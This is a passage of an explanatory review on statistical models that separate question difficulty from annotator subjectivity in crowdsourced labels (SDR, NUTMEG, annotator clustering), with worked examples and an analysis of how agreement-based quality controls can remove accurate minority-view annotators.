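Other researchers had noticed before Jin and Zhu that both difficulty and subjectivity produce disagreement. Jin and colleagues describe two earlier models. One sorted the answers to each question into groups, and the other related the spread of ratings to features of the item. Both models represented the combined effect of difficulty and subjectivity with a single quantity.

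SDR separates difficulty from hidden preferences by assuming that annotators answer in two stages. In the preference stage, the annotator forms a view of which option is right. In the recording stage, difficulty may cause them to give a different answer.

The preference stage is a form of matrix factorization. The model contains a small number of preferences that all annotators share. Preference m has a weight u(m, k) for each option k, and question j has a feature v(j, k) for each option. When an annotator with preference m considers question j,

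P(option k seems right) = e^(u(m, k) × v(j, k)) / [sum of e^(u(m, k′) × v(j, k′)) over all options k′]

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and each option's score is the product of weight and feature. The scores now depend on the annotator's preference as well as on the option.

The recording stage uses the Rasch formula:

P(the recorded answer is the one that seemed right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[a(i) − d(j)]))

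If the annotator fails, they are equally likely to record any of the other options. For a question with two options, let p be the probability that option 1 seems right and f the probability of recording the answer that seems right. Then

P(option 1 on record) = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

The extra term covers people who thought option 2 was right but recorded option 1 by mistake.

Here, "seems right" can mean that the annotator prefers an answer, as with the necklace answers, or that the annotator believes it, as with the false claim that antibiotics cure colds. The model can therefore treat a widespread false belief as a preference.

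### Why the model needs few preferences

Without restrictions, this model couldn't separate differences in preference from difficulty. Suppose ten annotators split six to four between options A and B. The preference stage alone could explain this if six people think A is right, four think B is right, and nobody makes a mistake. The recording stage could also explain it if all ten think A is right but the question is hard enough to lower their accuracy to 60%. If every annotator had their own weights, the preference stage could also fit many ordinary mistakes as differences in preference, and the data would give little reason to choose between the two explanations.

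SDR limits this freedom by describing all annotators with a shared set of preferences. With 100 annotators and two options, individual weights would require 200 numbers, while two shared preferences require only four, plus one per annotator for how often that person shows each preference. An annotator can show different preferences on different questions, but a prior (an assumption made before seeing the data) makes it likely that each person mostly shows one or a few.

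Jin and Zhu borrowed this prior from Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method for sorting documents into topics that assumes each document mostly concerns a few of them. A setting called the concentration controls how strong the assumption is. With two preferences and a concentration of 0.1 for each, we would expect about 81% of annotators to show the same preference on more than 90% of questions. With a concentration of 1, only 20% would. A prior that favours lopsided shares, as the first does, is called sparse.

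Under a sparse prior, the preference stage can explain an annotator's answers well only if they match one of the shared preferences across many questions. Random mistakes don't follow such a pattern, so the model usually explains them better as a result of difficulty. SDR therefore relies on correlations across questions, which vote totals don't contain.

The prior favours simple explanations, and these may be wrong. If liking long answers had nothing to do with liking the first "Jabberwocky" recipe, people would fall into four groups on those two questions alone. Ten unrelated tastes with two sides each would make 1,024 groups. A model with two or three preferences can't represent that many, so it would have to treat some real tastes as mistakes or indecision.

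### Two questions with the same split

To see how the stages work together, suppose half of the annotators always show preference L, with weights (2, 1) for options 1 and 2, and the other half always show preference S, with weights (1, 2). Every annotator has an ability of 2.

A hard, objective question has features (2, −2) and a difficulty of 2. The two options score 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × (−2) = −2 for group L, and 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × (−2) = −4 for group S. Option 1 scores six points higher in both groups, so 99.8% of annotators think it is right. But their ability minus the difficulty is zero, so they record the option they think is right only half the time.

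An easy, subjective question has features (2, 2) and a difficulty of 0. For group L, the scores are 4 and 2, so option 1 seems right to 88% of the group. For group S, the scores are 2 and 4, so option 1 seems right to 12%. Ability now exceeds difficulty by two points, so annotators record the option that seems right to them 88% of the time. In group L, the share who record option 1 is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%.

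| | Hard objective question | Easy subjective question |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 seems right to L | 99.8% | 88% |
| Option 1 seems right to S | 99.8% | 12% |
| Annotators record what seems right | 50% | 88% |
| L records option 1 | 50% | 79% |
| S records option 1 | 50% | 21% |
| All annotators record option 1 | 50% | 50% |

Answers to both questions split 50/50 overall. An analyst can see the difference only by knowing who belongs to which group, and can identify the groups only from answers to several questions.

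The features show why one question is objective and the other is not. Because all the weights are positive, a positive feature makes an option attractive to everybody and a negative one makes it unattractive. When both options have the same positive feature, each group's choice depends on its own weights. If developers swapped the two options of the easy question, its features would become (−2, −2), and L would favour option 2. The model can therefore capture a preference for long answers whether the long answer comes first or second.

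Even with all these numbers, an analyst can't tell why a particular person gave a particular answer. On the hard question, nearly everybody who recorded option 2 made a mistake. On the easy question, 21% of group L recorded option 2. Half of them thought option 1 was right and recorded option 2 by mistake, and the other half really thought option 2 was right. If an analyst changed all of these answers to match the group, half of the changes would erase real opinions.

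### Estimating the numbers

In real data, the analyst knows only the recorded answers. Jin and Zhu estimate everything else by alternating between two steps.

One step assigns a preference to each answer at random, favoring preferences that make the recorded answer probable and that the same annotator's other answers are already assigned to. Suppose an annotator records option 2 on the easy subjective question, and the program has currently assigned 18 of their other answers to L and one to S. Option 2 has a probability of 0.21 under L and 0.79 under S. With a concentration of 0.1 added to each count, the program compares 0.21 × 18.1 = 3.80 with 0.79 × 1.1 = 0.87, so it assigns the answer to L 81% of the time. One unusual answer is rarely enough to change the model's estimate of an annotator's preference, but a series of them would be.

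In the other step, the program keeps those assignments fixed and adjusts the abilities, difficulties, weights and features to make the recorded answers more probable. It uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the slope of a function towards its best value. Bell-shaped priors discourage extreme values. The program adds up the probabilities for every option that could have seemed right to each annotator, so it doesn't have to choose one.

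The analyst must also choose the number of preferences. Jin and Zhu hide one answer from each annotator, fit the model to the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden answers. They repeat this with 100 random selections of hidden answers for each number of preferences, and keep the number that gives the best predictions. An extra preference that only fits noise should make the predictions worse. If a single preference gives the best predictions, everyone shares the same idea of what is right, and SDR becomes very similar to GLAD.

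The same procedure sets the priors for ability and difficulty, which affect how much disagreement the model attributes to taste. Jin and Zhu warn that if the estimated abilities exceed the difficulties for most answers, the model will treat most answers as correct and tend to use more preferences to explain the disagreement. Choosing the priors by how well the model predicts is sensible, but two settings could predict almost equally well and still attribute different amounts of disagreement to taste.

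### From preferences to groups

Few questions get enough answers to show directly which options different people regard as right. Jin and Zhu note that three or five annotators per question is usual. They therefore group annotators after fitting the model, by how often each person shows each preference across all questions. They can then estimate a group's view on a question that hardly any of its members answered.

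They form the groups with K-means, a method that assigns each annotator to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They choose the number of groups by finding the point where adding another brings little improvement. There can be more groups than preferences. With two preferences, for example, one group may mostly show L, another may mostly show S, and a third may alternate. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that takes the annotator groups as given and estimates a separate true answer for each.

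Each group in SDR has its own most probable right answer to each question. Developers who need a single label can use the answer of the largest group or of the group with the highest average ability. Jin and Zhu used the largest group because they expected the reference answers for their fairly simple tasks to reflect mainstream opinion. They suggest that choosing by ability could reveal the views of an expert minority. Using the largest group's answer brings back majority rule, although the model is designed to remove the effect of mistakes first. Developers who care about the minority's taste need to keep every group's answer.

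### The subjectivity score

SDR has a difficulty number for every question but none for subjectivity. Jin and Zhu calculate one afterwards, as the expected number of distinct right answers across groups. They estimate it with a simulation of 50,000 rounds. In each round, the simulation draws a preference for every group, in proportion to how often the group's members show it, and then draws an answer that seems right under that preference. The score is the average number of different answers per round. The calculation leaves out the recording stage, so slips don't directly raise the score.

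With two groups and two options, no simulation is necessary. The groups give either one distinct answer or two, so

score = 1 + P(the groups' answers differ) = 1 + p(L) × [1 − p(S)] + p(S) × [1 − p(L)]

Here p(L) and p(S) are the probabilities that option 1 seems right to each group. For the hard objective question, both are 0.9975, and the score is 1.005. For the easy subjective question, they are 0.88 and 0.12, and the score is 1.79. The two questions have identical votes, but their scores are near opposite ends of a scale from one to two.

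The score also depends on how consistent the groups are. If members of L and S each showed the other group's preference on 10% of questions, the score of the same easy question would fall to 1.69.

### When the score misleads

Suppose option 1 seems right to half of L and half of S. The two groups' answers will differ half the time, and the score will be 1.5. That score places the question halfway between objective and purely subjective, even though the groups don't disagree systematically and knowing an annotator's group wouldn't help predict their answer.

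The score mixes disagreement between groups with indecision within each group. It is 1.40 both when option 1 seems right to 99% of L and 60% of S, and when it seems right to 72% of each. With two groups and two options, a score above 1.5 shows that the groups lean in opposite directions, but a lower score doesn't show whether they differ.

Adding groups makes the problem worse. Three evenly undecided groups would score 1.75 and four would score 1.875, because more draws are more likely to include both options. The simulation also gives every group equal weight, so five people with an unusual view can raise the score as much as 500 can. That may suit a developer who wants to protect minorities, but the score doesn't measure how common a disagreement is.

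An analyst could remove the indecision by subtracting the rate at which two draws from the same group would differ, averaged over the groups. With two groups and two options, the remainder is [p(L) − p(S)]². This is 0.58 for the easy subjective question and zero whenever the groups agree, however undecided they are. Repeat tests follow the same logic.

No such correction can help if the estimated features are wrong, and they can be very uncertain for hard questions. At a difficulty of 2, annotators with an ability of 2 record either option half the time whatever they think. Their answers to such a question contain no information about its features. Annotators with an ability of 4 would reveal the difference:

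| Features of a question with difficulty 2 | Ability 2: L and S record option 1 | Ability 4: L records option 1 | Ability 4: S records option 1 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2), objective | 50% | 88% | 88% | 1.005 |
| (2, 2), subjective | 50% | 79% | 21% | 1.79 |
| (0, 0), everyone undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |

If everybody had an ability of 2, the priors alone would determine the estimated features of these three questions. Priors centred on zero would pull the estimates towards the bottom row, giving a hard objective question a score near 1.5. Developers should therefore check that some of the people who answered a hard question were able enough to get it right before trusting its subjectivity score.

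## How well such models recover the difference

Nobody knows the true difficulty or subjectivity of most real questions, so researchers can't check a model's estimates directly. They have mostly tested whether a model can predict answers they hid from it. Some have also used simulated annotators, whose tastes and mistakes they know because they wrote the program.

### One preference or several

Jin and Zhu tested SDR on ten data sets from earlier crowdsourcing projects. Four covered factual questions, such as the breed of a dog or whether two product descriptions refer to the same item. The other six also involved judgment, such as whether a document is relevant to a search. One of these six consisted of five small image tasks, which Jin and Zhu analysed separately, making ten partly subjective tasks in all.

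If SDR separates taste from error, a single preference should predict hidden answers best on the factual tasks, and two or more should do better on the others. All fourteen tasks followed this pattern. A second preference reduced accuracy on every factual task, by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and increased it on every partly subjective one. A third preference never helped further, though it tied with two on one relevance task. These are some of the scores, in percent:

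| Task | One preference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds (factual) | 69.7 | 66.3 | – |
| Matching products (factual) | 84.0 | 82.9 | – |
| Beauty of images, first set | 67.4 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Fashion items in pictures | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Relevance, second set | 44.3 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Adult content | 74.7 | 74.9 | 74.5 |

The gains were small, at 2.1 points on the first beauty task and between 0.2 and 0.8 points on the other nine tasks, and the paper gives no margins of error. If the models with one and two preferences made different predictions for 5% of the hidden answers, Jin and Zhu would need about 32,000 hidden answers to distinguish the adult-content task's gain of 0.25 points from chance. That task's data set contains 3,324 answers, and hiding 100 different selections of them doesn't add new answers.

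The consistent direction of the results across tasks is better evidence than any single margin. Jin and Zhu used the hidden answers to choose the model's priors, which could favour a more flexible model. But the second preference had the same advantage on the factual tasks and still made predictions worse.

These results show that annotators' answers are correlated on the partly subjective tasks, but taste may not be the reason. SDR found three groups of annotators on a task about whether images show the sky, and four on a task about beauty. Few people have a taste in what counts as sky, so the three groups may reflect different readings of borderline images. One image showed the sky of another planet, and SDR rated it as hard but fairly objective. Jin and Zhu find this reasonable because an expert would recognise the sky. However, some annotators may have recognised it but wondered whether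 an alien sky counts, which would make the question underspecified. SDR does not estimate underspecification separately.

### Several truths scored against one

Jin and Zhu also tested how often SDR picks the answer labeled correct in the data set. They compared it with majority voting, GLAD, Dawid-Skene, a version of Dawid-Skene with communities of annotators, and Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds (MdWC), which assumes one true answer but gives each annotator several hidden factors and biases.

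| Task | Questions | SDR | Best rival | Extra questions SDR got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, first set | 1,787 | 0.500 | 0.470 | 54 |
| Relevance, second set | 585 | 0.475 | 0.460 | 9 |
| Fashion | 3,837 | 0.873 | 0.870 | 13 |
| Facial expressions | 584 | 0.642 | 0.640 | 1 |
| Adult content | 333 | 0.760 | 0.759 | less than 1 |

Only the first relevance task shows a substantial advantage. Jin and Zhu left out the image tasks because 60 questions were too few to separate the models.

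This test doesn't suit SDR well, because the model estimates a right answer for each group of annotators but the data sets supply only one per question. Jin and Zhu therefore compared the supplied answer with the one SDR estimated for the largest group. SDR's score would not improve if it correctly found that a minority had a different but defensible answer, and it would lose a point if the supplied answer was the minority's, even if it had found both. Xu and Jurgens make the same criticism of accuracy scores in general, which assume a single correct label.

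Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to preferences. On a factual task about identifying ducks, SDR matched 69% of the supplied answers and GLAD matched 62%. SDR used a single preference there, so its higher score can't come from separating preferences. The Rasch formula, which allows for deceptive questions, may explain the difference.

Predicting each annotator's next answer is a fairer test because it rewards correct predictions of minority answers. SDR ranked first on seven of the ten partly subjective tasks and second on the other three. Its advantage was statistically significant over GLAD and both versions of Dawid-Skene, but not over MdWC, which it beat by an average of 0.4 percentage points. MdWC assumes one truth and biased annotators, yet it predicted these answers almost as well as SDR, which assumes several truths. Developers therefore need other evidence to tell which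 description is right.

### Five people rank sixty images

Jin and Zhu tested the two estimates most directly by asking five students to rank the 60 images from the image tasks, once by difficulty and once by subjectivity. Three of the students were keen photographers and two were novices. They ranked the images alone, then merged their rankings through discussion and majority vote. They also sorted the images into three levels of difficulty and three of subjectivity.

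Jin and Zhu report a strong correlation between SDR's estimates and the merged rankings, but show it only in charts, without a coefficient. In one example, an image that plainly contained no sky got the lowest estimates for both difficulty and subjectivity. In another, SDR estimated higher subjectivity for a landscape than for a picture of a single object, and Jin and Zhu suggest that scenery is more likely to resonate with people.

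The images apparently came in five sets of twelve, two about beauty and three about recognising things. A ranking based only on the knowledge that judging beauty is more subjective than spotting a computer could correlate well with the students' ranking. Correlations within each set would be more informative. The image data were also unusually rich, since 402 annotators answered every question. Three of the other data sets had three answers per question, and nobody compared SDR's estimates with human rankings on those.

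### When the groups are known in advance

SDR has to work out who belongs to which group. The 2025 model in *NUTMEG* avoids this problem by requiring the analyst to supply the groups, usually from demographic information. It assumes that annotators produce labels as follows:

1. Each group has its own true label for each question.
2. For each question, an annotator either tries to answer or "spams". Annotator j tries with probability θ(j), which measures their competence.
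3. An annotator who tries always gives their group's true label.
4. An annotator who spams picks a label according to personal habit, such as usually clicking "yes".

"Spam" here includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate carelessness. The model extends MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013. MACE follows the same steps but assumes that each item has one true label for everybody.

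Suppose four annotators from a large group call an email polite, and one from a small group calls it rude. Each annotator tries 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two labels at random, so each gives their group's true label with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. MACE would put the odds that the email is polite at 6,859 (19³) to 1 and treat the fifth vote as spam. NUTMEG would also conclude that the large group considers the email polite, but give a 95% probability that the small group considers it rude.

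That 95% depends on a single vote. If the two groups agreed about every email, a lone member of the small group would still give the wrong label 5% of the time, and NUTMEG would usually report a difference between the groups.

NUTMEG also has no term for difficulty. If a hard question makes everyone guess, the model can only account for the guesses by lowering its estimates of the annotators' competence. If the question misleads most of one group, the model will treat their wrong answer as the true label for that group. So NUTMEG separates group differences from individual unreliability, which is only part of what SDR is designed to do.

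### What simulated groups reveal

NUTMEG simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 questions with two possible labels. Each question got five labels, so annotators gave about 17 each. The share of questions on which the groups truly differed ranged from zero to 100%, and the average spam rate from zero to 25%.

NUTMEG recovered the majority's labels about as well as MACE, Dawid-Skene and three other methods, and did much better for the minority when the groups often differed. The other methods return one label for both groups, so they could not recover the minority's labels where the groups disagreed. The correlation between annotators' estimated and true competence averaged 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. Both MACE and Dawid-Skene can underestimate the competence of annotators who hold a minority view.

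The model was less accurate at the extremes. It overestimated disagreement when the groups almost always agreed, as we would expect from the example of the lone vote, and underestimated it when they almost always differed.

The model needs more labels per question to recover the true labels of a smaller group. In a further simulation, the groups differed on 20% of questions and the spam rate was 10%. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, the model recovered 92% of the minority's true labels from five labels per question, while copying the majority's label would have been right 80% of the time. When the minority made up 10%, the model would have needed more than 15 labels per question to do as well.

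Random assignment explains much of this. With five labels per question, about 59% of questions get no label from a group that makes up 10% of annotators. Even with 15 labels, about 21% get none. NUTMEG can fill the gaps with a guess at the minority's view, based on other questions where the majority gave the same label. Developers would do better to deliberately assign members of small groups to each question than to buy more labels at random.

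All of these simulations assume, as the model does, that the analyst knows everyone's group and that all members of a group share the same truth. Real groups are rarely so uniform, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### NUTMEG on real ratings

The researchers then used NUTMEG to clean real ratings of politeness and offensiveness before training a language model to predict them. They grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education, leaving out groups that supplied 5% or less of the ratings. They compared the predictions for each group with ratings from new annotators in that group.

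For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than majority voting, MACE or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another.

When the researchers read the offensiveness texts, they found most of them highly subjective, so the result doesn't mean that the task is objective. Some people may take offense at an encouraging message that contains a swear word, for example, while others excuse an unkind one that sounds sarcastic. The researchers conclude that these differences didn't follow the demographic groups. If so, NUTMEG had the wrong groups and would have treated real differences of opinion as spam.

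### Groups inferred from agreement

Other researchers have tried to identify the groups of annotators from the labels themselves. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how well each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa. They used K-means to cluster annotators who agreed, took a majority vote within each cluster, and trained language models on the clusters' labels. They applied this to sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 40 data sets covering 18 languages.

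They formed clusters in only 15 of the 40 data sets. In the rest, the same few people had labelled every text, so each person counted as a cluster. These are the average scores across the 15, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones (macro-F1):

| Training method | One set of labels per annotator | One set per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 51.8 | 61.4 |
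| One model, all labels predicted together | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| One model, each set as a separate task | 57.2 | 64.1 |

A model trained on ordinary majority votes averaged 52.7, so clustering appears to add about 12 points at best. But in three data sets, that model scored almost exactly what it would have by giving every text the most common label, which suggests its training failed. Without those three, the advantage shrinks to about six points.

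The remaining gain doesn't show that the clusters represent different perspectives. Belay and colleagues attribute part of it to uneven workloads. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, for example, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, which is too few to train a good model. Merging annotators gives each model more examples, even if the annotators don't agree with each other. Training on random clusters of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from grouping annotators who agree.

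The final score also measures how well the models' combined vote matches the original majority label, so it has the same problem as the test of SDR. K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, which Belay and colleagues fixed in advance at three or five, based partly on how many people had labelled each text.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, grouped 348 annotators of English tweets by how often they called a tweet sexist and how often they agreed with the majority. Annotators in the three clusters labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets as sexist. The clusters may reflect three views of sexism, or lenient, average and strict use of the same definition. K-means would produce similar clusters from a continuous range of strictness. For Spanish annotators, two clusters scored best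 on the usual measure of cluster separation. Mohammadi and colleagues chose three, partly because the two-cluster solution grouped annotators who called 7% of tweets sexist with others who called 89% sexist.

### Demographic groups compared with inferred ones

Demographic groups have the advantage of being defined without the labels, but they often explain little. Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant relationship between their clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The strongest association was 0.13 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, reported a strongest association of 0.27, between annotators' political ideology and their use of the label "speculation".

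*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to the tweets. Mohammadi and colleagues cite it as showing that demographics explain roughly 8%, but the remaining 8% also includes all the unexplained variation, so demographics explain at most that much. Even so, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. A small group can differ a lot on average and still account for little of the total variation.

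In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help predict individual labels. They trained a language model on five tasks with 2,614 annotators in total, giving it the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an anonymous code for the annotator. Demographics improved predictions for annotators the model had seen in training, but the codes improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference.

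Demographics seem to help the model because they sometimes identify a person. The model improved most for annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and showed no consistent gain for people with common combinations. It had apparently learned how particular individuals label texts and very little about the groups they belong to.

Some of the evidence is positive. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxicity, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) cites a finding that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic. Knowing an annotator's group is probably most useful when the content concerns that group directly. Even then, a group's average may not hold for a particular member, and the ecological fallacy is to assume that it does. When Maurer and colleagues fitted their model to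 two sets of labels for the same texts, from annotators with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

Inferred groups can reflect any division among the annotators, including one that no questionnaire asks about. The division may also come from a shared mistake. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) reports a task about what counts as a dog, in which nine annotators labelled each image and the majority was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous images. Xu and Jurgens warn that confusion and fatigue can also contribute to apparent differences in perspective.

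Inferring groups from labels and then comparing the groups on the same labels exaggerates their differences. Suppose 100 annotators toss coins to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and an analyst divides them into the 50 who said "yes" most and the 50 who said it least. The two halves' rates of "yes" would differ by about 18 percentage points, but the gap would disappear on 20 new questions. Analysts should form the groups with one set of questions and compare them on another. NUTMEG's developers suggest supplying it with inferred groups but haven't tested this, and the same precaution would apply there.

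### How to check a fitted model

Analysts can first test such a model on their own data by hiding some answers and comparing predictions, as Jin and Zhu did. The model should outperform a version with a single preference by more than the margin of error, and should also outperform a simple mixed-effects model that accounts only for how each question and each annotator differs from average. If it doesn't outperform the mixed-effects model, the "preferences" may just be differences in how strict annotators are. Hiding all the answers of some annotators tests whether known groups help predict new people's answers.

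Models should be scored separately for each group, because a model can match the majority well and still fail to represent anyone else. Mohammadi and colleagues trained one language model for each of their three Spanish annotator clusters, using only that cluster's preferences. The model for the most lenient cluster called no tweets sexist, while the annotators in that cluster called 27% of them sexist. The model for the strictest cluster called 99.7% sexist, compared with its annotators' 68%. But when the three models voted, the two extreme ones cancelled each other out, and the combined result matched the annotators' majority better than any other method in that comparison.

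The analyst should also fit the model several times from different starting points, because SDR begins with random assignments and both SDR and K-means can settle on different solutions. Group numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. The analyst should instead compare how often two annotators who share a group in one run also share one in another, and whether the same questions come out as the most subjective. Maurer and colleagues went further and checked whether their effects held in separate batches of items with different annotators. Stability alone isn't enough, though, since groups based on strictness would probably reappear every time.

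A quick way to detect false groups is to shuffle the answers to each question among the people who answered it. This keeps the vote totals but breaks the links among each person's answers. If the model still finds several preference groups, they come from its assumptions. Shuffling also removes differences in ability, so a pattern that disappears could have come from either ability or taste.

Simulated data can show whether a model separates difficulty from taste, because the analyst knows the true source of each disagreement. The simulation should have as many annotators, questions and answers per question as the real data, because a model that works with 402 answers per question may fail with three. One version could contain only difficult questions and another only differences in taste. Both should have the same vote splits, as in the simulation by Saravanan and colleagues.

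A third version should contain shared mistakes. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) provides a template. It simulates twelve annotators, eleven of whom are copies of one another and make the same errors. Each labels a random 20% of the items, so the copying is hard to see. If the model classifies the copies as a group with its own preference, the analyst knows that a group in the real data could also come from shared mistakes.

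Finally, developers can plant questions whose type they already know. They might include 20 plainly hard questions, such as pairs of proofs with a hidden error, and 20 plainly subjective ones, such as which colour of shirt people prefer. A pilot should confirm that the two sets get similar vote splits. Developers can then compare each hard question with each subjective one and count how often the subjective one gets the higher subjectivity score. A model that guessed would be right in about 50% of the 400 pairs, and a result above about 68% would be unlikely by chance.

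Planting some common misconceptions, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds, would also show how the model scores a shared false belief. Researchers could also plant unclear cases and later add an example to the instructions. In the dog task, an example of how to label cartoon dogs removed much of the ambiguity, while examples helped less with animals that annotators could tell apart only if they knew the species.

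## How quality control fails when the two are confused

Most annotation projects rely on simpler checks than the models above, and these checks usually treat disagreement as a sign of bad work. That is often right for factual questions, but on subjective ones it can penalise people for their tastes. Developers who react by treating every label as an opinion make the opposite mistake of accepting errors as differences in taste.

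### What five common controls assume

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists the usual controls, including planting questions with known answers, removing annotators whose work seems poor, and removing items that annotators disagree on.

Gold questions work only if a careful annotator will reach the developers' answer. That holds for two proofs with a known error. For the necklace answers, a gold answer would only record the developers' own taste, and anyone who disagreed would look careless. Subjective projects can still use gold questions that have one clear answer. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a data set about how sure a speaker is that a statement is true. The data set included one control passage whose speaker plainly thought the statement true and one whose speaker plainly thought it false, and the researchers excluded everyone who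 failed either. The rule is fair but strict, since an annotator who slips on 5% of questions has almost a 10% chance of being excluded.

A second control compares each annotator with the majority. *SherLIiC* (2019), a data set about whether one statement implies another, excluded annotators who matched the majority answer less than 80% of the time. This assumes that the majority is right and that everyone gets equally hard questions. In SherLIiC, annotators were much more likely to disagree when the majority saw an implication, so anyone who happened to receive many such items would have scored lower.

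Reliability weights keep everybody's votes but count some more than others. Like the Dawid-Skene model, they normally assume one true answer. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to rank AI systems. The paper criticises majority voting for discarding disagreement, and its method keeps a probability for each possible level of correctness instead of choosing one. But the method still assumes that each item has a single hidden level, even when annotators only said which of two answers they preferred. It therefore treats an unusual taste as a tendency to make errors. Models with this assumption underestimated minority annotators' competence in NUTMEG's simulations for the same reason.

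Removing annotators goes further and gives their votes no weight. It assumes that the problem lies with the person and affects all their work. Failing several plain factual questions is good evidence of that, but an unpopular opinion about necklaces isn't. The choice can reverse the result, as it did in the PluriHarms simulations, where harm verdicts flipped.

Removing contested items doesn't blame annotators, but it rests on the assumption that a question has little value if people disagree about it. It removes both hard questions and matters of taste, so agreement rises automatically because only easy, uncontroversial questions remain.

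### A screen that removes the better annotators

Suppose 100 annotators each answer 50 factual questions and 50 questions of taste, all with two options. On every taste question, the same 70 people choose one option and the remaining 30 choose the other. The 30 get 95% of their factual answers right, and the 70 get 85% right. With this many votes, the majority label is almost always correct on the factual questions, and on the taste questions it is always the choice of the 70.

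| Answers that match the majority label | 70 with the majority taste | 30 with the minority taste |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 42.5 of 50 | 47.5 of 50 |
| Taste questions | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All questions | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| Factual questions alone | 85% | 95% |

SherLIiC's 80% rule would remove all 30 of the more accurate annotators. Of their 3,000 labels, 1,500 express taste, 1,425 are correct factual answers and only 75 are mistakes. The rule would leave the other 525 factual mistakes in the data.

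With three votes from the remaining annotators on each new factual question, the majority would be wrong 6.1% of the time, compared with 4.0% before the screen. The developers would probably still think the screen had worked, because agreement between two randomly chosen annotators would rise from about 68% to 87%.

Calculating agreement on the factual questions alone fixes the problem. Both groups then pass the 80% rule on average, and the group of 30 scores higher. Fifty questions is still a small sample for judging one person, so about 12% of the group of 70 would fall below 80% by chance. Developers also need to decide which questions are factual before they look at the votes.

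Just 16 taste questions among the 100 would be enough to cause the failure, because the 30 would then match the majority less than 80% of the time.

This failure depends on the same people repeatedly being in the minority. If each taste question split the annotators 70/30 independently of the others, everyone would match the majority on about 70% of them. The more accurate annotators would then score 82.5% overall and the others 77.5%, so the screen would mostly remove the less accurate ones. The risk of failure is greatest when annotators' tastes carry over from one question to the next, as a preference for short answers does.

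Removing every question with less than 80% agreement would instead discard all 50 taste questions, since only 70% of annotators agree on them. It would keep nearly all the factual questions, along with their 600 mistakes.

### What teams do in practice

Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, of whom eight reviewed some annotations by hand and four compared annotations with gold labels. Three believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single label for each.

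Trying to increase agreement can even change what a project measures. One interviewee's team, which was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, chose to label longer passages to increase agreement. A remark repeated three times might then count only once, although the interviewee thought repetition affects listeners.

The study identifies five sources of annotation problems and suggests solutions for each:

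| Source | What it means | Possible solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give feedback or remove them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions lack information | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The item lacks information | Process the data again or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories |
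| Identity | The annotator is not the kind of person whose answer the developers want | Remove such annotators |

Removing annotators is a suggested solution for only two of the five. Yet *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that managers often treat all low agreement as error, and reject and refuse to pay large numbers of annotators. That is unfair to the annotators, and it doesn't help if the instructions were unclear. Better instructions, the suggested solution for subjectivity, also have limits. They can tell annotators to apply a company's policy on length, but they won't make everybody like the same necklace answer.

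HelpSteer2 combined several controls. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how about 1,000 annotators scored AI answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale from 0 to 4:

1. Three people scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points.
2. The developers kept the three scores that agreed most.
3. Quality checks removed the work of annotators who seemed "untrusted" or consistently had low agreement with others.
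4. The developers dropped a pair of answers if the remaining scores for either one still differed by more than 2 points.

The last rule removed about 10% of the samples, and the whole process excluded about half of all annotations. Kappa for helpfulness rose from an initial 0.465 to 0.706 before the last rule and 0.791 after it. Some of the first increase probably reflects better work, because the developers had clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. The second increase came from deleting the largest disagreements, which would raise kappa regardless of what caused those disagreements.

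Keeping the three closest scores can completely hide a difference in taste. Suppose 70% of annotators would give an answer 4 and the other 30% would give it 0. Among five annotators, at least three must give the same score, so the three published scores would always be identical. They would be 4s about 84% of the time and 0s otherwise. The rule against contested pairs would never apply because the published scores would show no disagreement.

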